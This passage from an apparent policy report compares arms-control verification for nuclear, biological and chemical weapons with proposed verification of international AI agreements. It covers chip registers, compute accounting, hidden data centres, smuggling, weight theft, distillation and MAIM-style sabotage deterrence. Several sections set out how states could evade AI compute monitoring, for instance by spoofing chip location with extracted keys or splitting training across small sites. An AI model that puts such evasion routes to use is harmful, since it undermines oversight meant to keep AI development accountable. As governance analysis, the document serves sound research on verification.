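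South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Because the government wanted the inspectors to succeed, they were then able to spend about two years going through the records of its enrichment plant to confirm that it had kept nothing back.

Saudi Arabia may be the next test. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible. Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT and relies on the United States for much of its defence, so both the treaty and the alliance ought to hold it back.

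## Biology: a ban without inspectors, and control by scientists and suppliers

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has almost as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no inspectors. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes the treaty as a supplement to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Convention also prohibits countries from developing, making or keeping them.

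### A ban on purposes

Article I of the Convention, as reproduced by NTI, an American security non-profit, covers any microbe or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Convention has no list of forbidden organisms. A few grams of anthrax bacteria are therefore legal in a laboratory that tests vaccines and illegal in one that fills bombs. This wording has lasted well because it also covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. But an inspector would have to work out how a plant's owners intend to use it, a task that the American consultants of 1946 thought hopeless.

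Under Article X, members promise to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses as fully as possible. Many developing countries read this as a right to buy biotechnology. Exporting countries want to refuse sales that might help someone make a weapon, and some of them coordinate their refusals through the Australia Group. The two sides have argued about this at every review of the treaty.

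A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members can still veto action. In 1986 members also agreed to exchange information every year on their biodefence programmes and highest-security laboratories, but many never send any. The Convention's permanent staff is a handful of officials in Geneva.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the treaty, but it greatly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose civilian work on vaccines and medicines hid its work on weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who moved to the United States in 1992, said the network employed more than 30,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s, and that the whole programme, including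 the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Specialists doubt some of Alibek's claims, but they accept that this was the largest biological weapons programme in history.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of an accident at a weapons plant but had no right to inspect the site. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city to map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and farm animals had died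 in villages farther along the same line.

Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a biologist who campaigned for inspections, thought that a right to demand an investigation would have helped even if the Soviet Union had refused one. In *Allergic Reaction*, Rosenberg (2001) suggested that an open refusal might have drawn enough attention to restrain the later build-up. That is hard to believe, because the Soviet government expanded its programme through a decade of American accusations. But a refusal might have persuaded doubters like Meselson sooner.

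Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had given up the American weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union had no inspectors to confirm it. The Soviet Union was therefore competing with a programme that did not exist, as had happened with the missile gap.

### The protocol of 2001

In 1995 members of the Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under it, countries would declare the sites that would be most useful to a weapons programme. Inspectors would visit some of these at random and could make other visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. As a last resort, a member could ask for a "challenge investigation" of a site it suspected.

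On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators in Geneva that the United States could not accept the draft protocol and that no amendment would make it acceptable. The most persuasive reason in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) is the number of places to inspect. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. Any list of declared sites would therefore be close to a random sample, and inspectors would visit only some of the sites on it. Most visits would also be to countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to cheat.

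A hypothetical country has 10,000 relevant sites and declares 500 of them, and inspectors visit ten of the declared sites each year. A weapons laboratory placed at random among the 10,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a visit in any year. A declared site has a 2% chance each year, or about 18% over ten years.

Rosenberg replied that the visits were never meant to catch every cheat. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought that a government would ideally hide weapons work inside an ordinary commercial plant, where purchases of equipment look normal. If it had to declare the plant, it would not risk a visit and would have to build a secret site instead, which intelligence agencies might notice. This argument is reasonable, but some governments would surely accept a 2% risk, and the visits would do nothing about plants they did not have to declare.

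Mahley's second objection concerned trade secrets. A factory's capacity can reveal how large a market its owners expect, and the layout of its equipment may make it cheaper to run than a competitor's. A company could hide these things from inspectors, but rivals could then accuse it of hiding a weapon. His third objection concerned biodefence. The United States had declared a larger defensive programme than any other negotiating country, so it had more to lose. A full declaration could show an enemy where American defences were weak, while exemptions would make it easier for a country to hide violations.

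The objection about trade secrets was the weakest of the three. Rosenberg pointed out that the protocol was less intrusive than the chemical weapons treaty, which the United States had already joined, and that it gave the host country control over what inspectors saw. Other countries had reported on twelve trial visits and concluded each time that companies could protect their secrets. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that the effect on American sites "should be manageable". Rosenberg also noted that the United States had insisted on many of the loopholes it now complained about, including the ban on taking samples during ordinary visits.

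Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that, before Mahley spoke, delegates from more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a decision. After Mahley's speech, most of them saw no point in continuing. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the delegates could not even agree on a summary of their work, because they disagreed over whether it should blame the United States. Agreement had not been certain even before the speech, because China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan also had serious objections. Rosenberg thought that American silence earlier in the year had let these countries avoid defending their objections openly.

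In 2001 the United States rejected only the protocol, and it is still a member of the Convention. Mahley's statement named the BWC among the treaties that the United States supported. Some accounts wrongly say that the country left the Convention that year. Hughes, for example, wrote that the Bush administration "withdrew the United States from the BWC".

### The talks in late 2026

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to consider it along with six other subjects. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2025 it failed to adopt a final report. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that officials calculated at the end of the August 2026 session that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft.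 The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

That percentage overstates how close a deal is, because a country can withdraw its consent to any paragraph if the report as a whole fails. The chairman had also set aside some of the hardest questions, such as whether the new bodies could act only by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a decades-long dispute over export refusals and names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification. Less than a year earlier, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with the help of an AI system.

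Even complete success in December would not create an inspectorate. The draft would set up another group to discuss verification, a body to review new science and a body to organise help under Article X. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie heard some delegates wonder whether to move the work to the Geneva Protocol, which has no equivalent of the disputed Article X.

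### Why chemical weapons are easier to inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectors that the BWC lacks. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. By July 2023 they had confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

Chemistry is also dual-use, but Mahley explained in 2001 why it is easier to police than biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons have commercial uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants make them. Because the ingredients are poisonous and corrosive, those plants need equipment that an inspector can recognise. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious in itself, as a national uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan. Mahley said that almost any site of reasonable size could be used for biological weapons work.

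Counting also works badly for organisms because, unlike the uranium tracked in nuclear accounting, they multiply. With enough food, a single bacterium that divided every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day, weighing around 280 grams. A laboratory that declared one tube on Monday could have a full flask on Tuesday for innocent reasons. It could also grow a batch for a weapon and kill it with bleach before inspectors arrived. The amounts that matter are also far smaller than in nuclear inspection. Meselson's team calculated that less than a gram of spores may have caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk, though others think it was more.

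Inspectors would also have learned little about the Soviet programme by counting finished weapons, because the programme relied heavily on factories that could start production when war threatened. Alibek said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year.

Inspectors can sometimes find evidence of a biological weapons program by tracking supplies of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. In the 1990s UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it, when its hospitals needed very little. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. But these inspectors had sweeping powers, which Iraq had accepted only after losing a war.

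Chemical inspections have failed too. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017. The treaty lets members request challenge inspections at short notice, but none is known to have done so.

### What scientists and suppliers control

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different species. They worried, for instance, about putting genes from a cancer-causing virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. They put off the most dangerous experiments altogether. In 1976 the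 US government's medical research agency turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded.

Most researchers kept to the rules. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and the people doing the experiments would have been the first to fall ill. The organisers had left biological weapons off the meeting's agenda. Soviet scientists attended, and the Soviet weapons programme was beginning to use the same techniques at about that time.

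Smallpox is the closest biology has come to an international administration. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, it persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. Since the 1980s only two official stocks have existed, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams inspect both sites every two years, and a WHO committee reviews proposed experiments. No other laboratory may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material.

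This arrangement has worked largely because it requires little of anyone. No industry needs live smallpox virus, and few laboratories wanted to keep it after 1978, when an infection linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer. The arrangement also leaves the two host governments, not the WHO, to own and guard the stocks. The WHO's members have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy the stocks.

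WHO oversight also did not prevent the worst abuse. Alibek says the Soviet Union weaponized smallpox while it held one of the official stocks. The Russian stock is now at Vector, a Siberian institute that once belonged to Biopreparat. In 2014 American officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom near Washington. Canadian researchers rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for roughly $100,000. A virus is much harder to control when scientists can make it without access to an existing stock.

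That leaves much of the control to the companies that sell DNA. Many of them compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but in most countries this is voluntary. Screening costs money, and a company that turns away a suspicious customer may lose the sale to one that doesn't screen. In a test described in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In the United States, rules issued in 2024 required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules. Better screening would hinder a lone attacker or a small group, but it would do little to stop a government, which can make its own DNA.

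Scientists are debating whether anyone should make a "mirror" bacterium, which does not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from the left-handed form and its DNA from the right-handed one, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought it would take at least a decade to make one, and recommended that nobody try and that funders refuse to pay for the work.

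Critics answer that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. They also fear that broad restrictions would stop useful work on mirror-image molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs. The argument is therefore mostly about where research should stop. Banning complete mirror cells would prevent very little useful work at present, but banning the parts that lead towards them would prevent more.

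Like CRN's nanofactory, mirror life has not been built and might spread out of control. Unlike the nanofactory, it was never expected by its supporters to end poverty, which makes it easier to give up. Hughes thought it impossible to give up technologies with large peaceful uses, but scientists may manage to give up mirror bacteria.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

Influenza vaccines depend on countries sending samples of new strains. For decades countries sent these free to laboratories working with the WHO, which passed them to drug companies. In early 2007 Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu had killed more people than in any other country, stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesia was giving away viruses and would then be unable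 to afford the vaccines made from them.

CRN had expected a country without fair access to start its own programme. Indonesia did look for a partner to help it make vaccines, and signed a preliminary agreement with the American company Baxter, but its main response was to withhold virus samples that other countries needed. This made the world less safe, because scientists could not see how the virus was changing, but it also led governments to agree on new terms in 2011. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, a vaccine manufacturer that receives viruses from the WHO's network signs a contract in advance. It may promise, for example, to donate at least a tenth of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic. Companies also pay a combined total of about $28 million a year towards pandemic preparations. There has been no influenza pandemic since the framework was agreed, so it is not known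 whether manufacturers would keep their promises.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend this bargain to other diseases. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, summarises the terms in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest at affordable prices.

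The members left the details to an annex, and no country can sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. They missed their first deadline in May 2026. The latest round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more will follow between January and March 2027. The members now aim to finish by the WHO's assembly in May 2027.

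Developing countries want binding contracts with drug companies, Cullinan reported from the September round in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). They have good reason to want them early, because a country with a new virus can bargain while it has the only samples but loses that advantage as soon as the disease crosses a border. The annex has to cover data as well as samples, because companies can design some vaccines from a genetic sequence alone.

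African governments have gone further and proposed that samples and data stay under the control of countries or regional centres, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. A manufacturer would then need one agreement with the country or centre for access and another with the WHO for sharing the benefits. That would protect countries from what happened to Indonesia, but it could cause weeks of delay at the start of an outbreak if the parties had not signed in advance. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, adds that delegates had still not settled which pathogens to cover, or whether to leave out influenza.

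The United States, which has many of the largest drug companies, says it left the WHO in January 2026. American companies could presumably still sign contracts, but their government would have no duty to make them do so.

### Effects on national weapons programmes

Only the chemical treaty has led to large reductions that outsiders could measure. UN inspectors ended Iraq's biological programme, but only after a war. The rules for smallpox cut the number of countries with known stocks to two. Asilomar and DNA screening targeted accidents and private misuse, and there is no sign that either held back a government that wanted a weapon.

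The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to judge. Few countries are known to have made biological weapons since 1975, and CBW Events gives the Convention much of the credit. But the United States had given them up before the treaty existed. It had nuclear weapons and did not want to advertise a cheaper substitute to poorer countries. Many generals also disliked weapons that take days to work and can blow back on their own troops. In June 2001, US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that 13 countries were trying to acquire biological weapons. His figure may be too high, since American intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq soon afterwards, but nobody can make a much better estimate without inspectors.

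The Soviet programme continued for some seventeen years after the Convention came into force. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev. The Convention gave them a legal basis for complaining, but the evidence had come from a defector. Yeltsin ordered an end to the work in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Later that year Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

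## Finding a secret programme in time, and stopping it

Biopreparat had been running for about fifteen years when one of its directors defected and described it to the British. A regime can prevent that only if other governments find a secret programme, agree on a response and carry it out before the programme succeeds:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time.

The time available to stop a secret programme starts running out when a state decides to break the rules, and a delay at any stage can use up all of it. Inspectors caught North Korea early enough, but other governments never agreed on a response that would stop it. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026.

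| Technology | Scarce input | What outsiders can see | Time to detect | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Uranium, enrichment machinery | Mines, large plants, traces of uranium | One month for stolen bomb material (official target); about 17 years for Iran's early enrichment work (record) | Three months to over a year for Iran's first bomb's worth of uranium, 2015–2019 (calculated) |
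| Biology | None | Very little | About 15 years for Biopreparat (record) | Weeks or months for a state with a suitable plant (guess) |
| Molecular manufacturing | None known | Almost nothing | Unknown | Hours or days after someone gets an unlocked factory (guess) |
| AI | Advanced chips | Large data centres | Untested | Days to years (guess) |

Only the nuclear breakout times are based on known equipment. If Iran needed three months to break out and inspectors met their one-month target for detection, other governments would have had two months to decide and act. No committee could act fast enough against a nanofactory that copies itself in about an hour, so nearly all the protection would have to come from the lock.

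### Why a chokepoint matters more than the institution

A chokepoint is a scarce input that only a few suppliers can provide. Their sales records show who has it, so cheating can be detected sooner. Breakout also takes longer, because a cheat who needs more of the input cannot get it elsewhere. The form of the institution mostly affects how quickly governments decide what to do. Even an excellent international administration for biology would have almost nothing to count, while two hostile governments with no common institution could learn a good deal about each other's AI programmes from the records of a few chip companies.

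AI depends on hardware that unusually few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is currently infeasible because it would be too big and complex.

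But nearly all of these companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it, so China has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. A chokepoint also does nothing about chips people have already bought.

### Checking the chips that states declare

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say, and that nobody has a large number of undeclared chips.

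The simplest tool is a register of chips, with visits to check it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how the American export-control office could do this. A company would upload its records, and inspectors would check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and take photographs of them marked with the time and place. If 100 chips were missing from a data centre of 10,000, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten were missing, the chance would be about 26%.

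Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought states could begin such inspections immediately, using cameras to confirm that chips were not moved between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes inspection as ready to use, but adds that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

Chips could also report their own location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server's query and the chip's reply take no more than ten milliseconds in total, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expected that chips would need better protection against tampering before states could rely on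 this method.

Finding out what a chip is doing is harder than finding the chip. One method is compute accounting, in which a data centre logs its work to show that it had too few chip-hours left over for a forbidden training run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the lowest ceiling in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, would take nearly 700,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, assuming a realistic 400 trillion operations a second. The centre could not have hidden such a run in one month, but unexplained chip-hours add up, as unexplained plutonium does, so it could have hidden one over two months.

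Researchers have proposed several ways to confirm the logs:

- Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order".
- Power meters could show whether the chips were working harder than the log implied. Telling one kind of work from another by power use alone is probably difficult if the owner is trying to deceive.
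- Devices on the network cables could record what chips send one another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence to analyse.
- Engineers could restrict the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology.
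- A secure processor beside each chip could check its memory against the declared work, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

Most of these methods don't yet work well enough to use against a determined government. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues thought that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. Putting inspectors in data centres, instead of relying on sensors, can make up for some of this, but governments and companies will be reluctant to let them in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studied five families of possible agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance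 Initiative, which released the study, wrote that an ideal scheme would prove compliance while keeping "both actors' most important secrets" secure. In 2001 the United States objected to inspections of drug factories partly because they might expose secrets.

Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and ordinary spying are available now. Baker and colleagues considered it unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is about 87%, compared with about 18% if 20 people know. Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of staff, suggests that the chance per person can be far below 1% in a police state.

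### Chips that nobody declared

A perfect log of declared chips is little use if a state has undeclared chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. Large data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment. An automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. This was one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Small sites are also hard to find in electricity records, because a site using a tenth of a megawatt looks much like millions of ordinary businesses.

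The table combines these findings with the time a hidden cluster would need to exceed three proposed limits on training compute, again assuming 400 trillion operations a second per chip. For comparison, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside estimates.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | Visibility if nobody disguises the site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
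|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None; fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Low; cooling like a hotel's or hospital's | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | High | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very high | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

If the smallest dangerous computing run takes 10²⁷ operations, a secret programme needs about 100,000 chips to finish one within a year, and a site that size is hard to conceal. If 10²⁴ operations are enough, the chips would fit in a shipping container. Disguise makes sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten thought that nobody could entirely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

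More efficient training pushes a regime towards the lower ceilings. If better methods let a developer train the same model with a tenth of the operations, the ceiling has to fall tenfold to keep covering it, and smaller sites become capable of training it. States could try to restrict research into more efficient training. But inspectors can look for this research only on the chips they monitor, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, so a cheat could develop better methods in a secret data centre and use them there.

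The number of chips that could be hidden is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expected further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who have proposed a deal between the United States and China called Plan A, think investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would still leave about 300,000 missing if Epoch's total is right.

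Smuggling is one reason the records are incomplete. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with a fake company's name. Many smuggled chips probably end up in ordinary commercial data centres, and a Chinese government that joined an agreement could declare them. But other governments would have no reliable sales record to check the declaration against.

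The missing chips are presumably scattered among many owners, and a cheat would have to collect them. The chips might not all need to be in one building, because developers are learning to train a single model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warned that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so they preferred tracking chips to searching for data centres.

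According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's designers reply that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the legal projects. This is reassuring if the main fear is that a cheat will overtake everyone else, but much less so if AI above a certain level is dangerous wherever it is built, because a slow project may still reach that level. The designers disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan, and *Additional research for Plan A* notes "substantial uncertainty" about their estimates.

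A thief can avoid training a model by stealing a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours to copy over a fast office connection, and the thief would then need only enough chips to run the model. In 2025 TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quoted researchers who considered security at leading AI companies "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks".

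A competitor can also learn from a model without stealing the file, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Ian Williams reports in *The Spectator* that the American company Anthropic found 24,000 fraudulent accounts with more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages about 670 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. A distilled copy is unlikely to be as good as the original, but a register of chips would not reveal that anyone had made it.

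### Sanctions and shutdown

Sanctions are usually too slow to stop a programme that is close to success. In the nuclear case they worked mainly as a threat, against governments that had much to lose and had not yet started a programme. Refusing to sell AI chips to a violator would limit the growth of its programme but leave it with the chips it already had.

Inspectors inside a data centre could act much faster, by cutting the power to every chip from one point. This works only while the host government lets them stay. A government that threw them out of a centre with 100,000 chips would clearly warn the world, but on the figures in the table it could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations three days later. The consultants of 1946 had hoped that other countries would have months to respond after a government seized a plant.

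Several proposals would build controls into the chips, which would stop working unless someone regularly renewed their licence. This is close to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's idea of a nanofactory that disables itself when it loses contact with the network, and both raise the question of who could shut the devices down. Baker and colleagues were wary of verification tools that can also be used to punish, and suggested requiring several parties to approve any use of them.

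The remaining option is force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries in a moratorium on advanced AI should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant this as a last resort for enforcing an international agreement. A later proposal relies on the threat of sabotage even without such an agreement.

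### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, and that if both sides knew this, neither would try. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

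"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that begins with spying and secretly corrupting training runs, and rises through open cyberattacks to bombing data centres and wider hostilities. It also proposes that rivals tell one another what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, has suggested a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

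David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objected that this line comes too late, because dangerous capabilities may be only days or weeks away by the time a rival crosses it. A government could also approach the line gradually, handing a little more of the research to AI each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and Abecassis preferred to threaten retaliation much earlier, over chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can see.

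In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. If spies needed two months to discover it, leaders needed one to decide, and sabotage took another, MAIM would work against a recursion that took six months but fail against one that took three. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither side can show that its figure is right.

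AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress that comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built comparatively cheaply. A government might miss a breakthrough like that, or mistake a national cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Spying closely enough to tell the difference could itself provoke a crisis, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too.

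Hendrycks and Khoja accepted much of this, but blamed the race rather than their proposal. They argued that frightened governments with poor information would consider sabotage anyway, and that warnings and inspections agreed between states would make mistakes less likely. They also said a red line need not be exact, noting that the United States has never defined precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response. Abecassis had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but under MAIM it gets those inspections by making the threat.

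Sabotage might also not do enough harm to deter a state. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses its programme whether it stops or rivals wreck it, so it may as well continue. Suppose, with invented figures, that success is worth 100, losing the programme is worth 0, and sabotage works 80% of the time. Continuing is then worth 20 and stopping is worth 0. To deter the state, a successful attack would have to do more than 25 in damage beyond the loss of the programme, and that extra damage makes escalation likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threat would apply only to the riskiest methods, so a state could keep most of its AI industry by choosing safer ones. This is a good answer if rivals can tell the methods apart.

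Abecassis doubted that sabotage would work even that often. Developers can restore a corrupted model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only 11% of those it could have hit. In the war games he had seen, sabotage slowed AI programmes but never halted them.

In September 2025, three months after the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against the country's nuclear programme. Later events do not support their case. The strikes destroyed the known plants, but inspectors lost track of the uranium, and the United States and Israel attacked again eight months after the first strikes. An attack on data centres could similarly drive an AI programme into smaller, hidden sites, making the next violation harder to find.

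Rehman's colleague Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposed mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Karl Mueller, another of Rehman's colleagues, also wanted to deter conflict by making AI development more resilient, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). That conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs each side's projects to stay vulnerable. If a state hardened its data centres and also refused inspection, Hendrycks and Khoja would take the hardening as evidence that it meant to dominate the others.

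## Designs for an international AI project

If the United States and China built advanced AI together, neither would need to threaten the other's data centres. Researchers have proposed several designs for a joint project, and others that do not involve one. The designs differ on who owns the technology, who votes, who can use it and what happens to countries that stay out.

| Design | Owner | Votes | Access | Outsiders |
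|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Governments and companies that buy shares | Governments, by shareholding; the US has 52% | Members, and on limited terms countries that stop training the largest models | Lose AI-related trade if they keep training |
| A laboratory like CERN | Member governments | One per country at CERN | Everyone, if it publishes as CERN does | Free to compete, unless a separate treaty stops them |
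| MAGIC, a closed monopoly | Member governments | No rule proposed | Members get the benefits, but few see the research | Cannot buy AI chips |
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders anywhere | Shareholders, some with extra votes | Customers, within the host country's export rules | Free to compete or buy shares |
| Certified countries | Companies and states, as now | The states that set the standards | As now | Certified countries refuse their AI-based goods |
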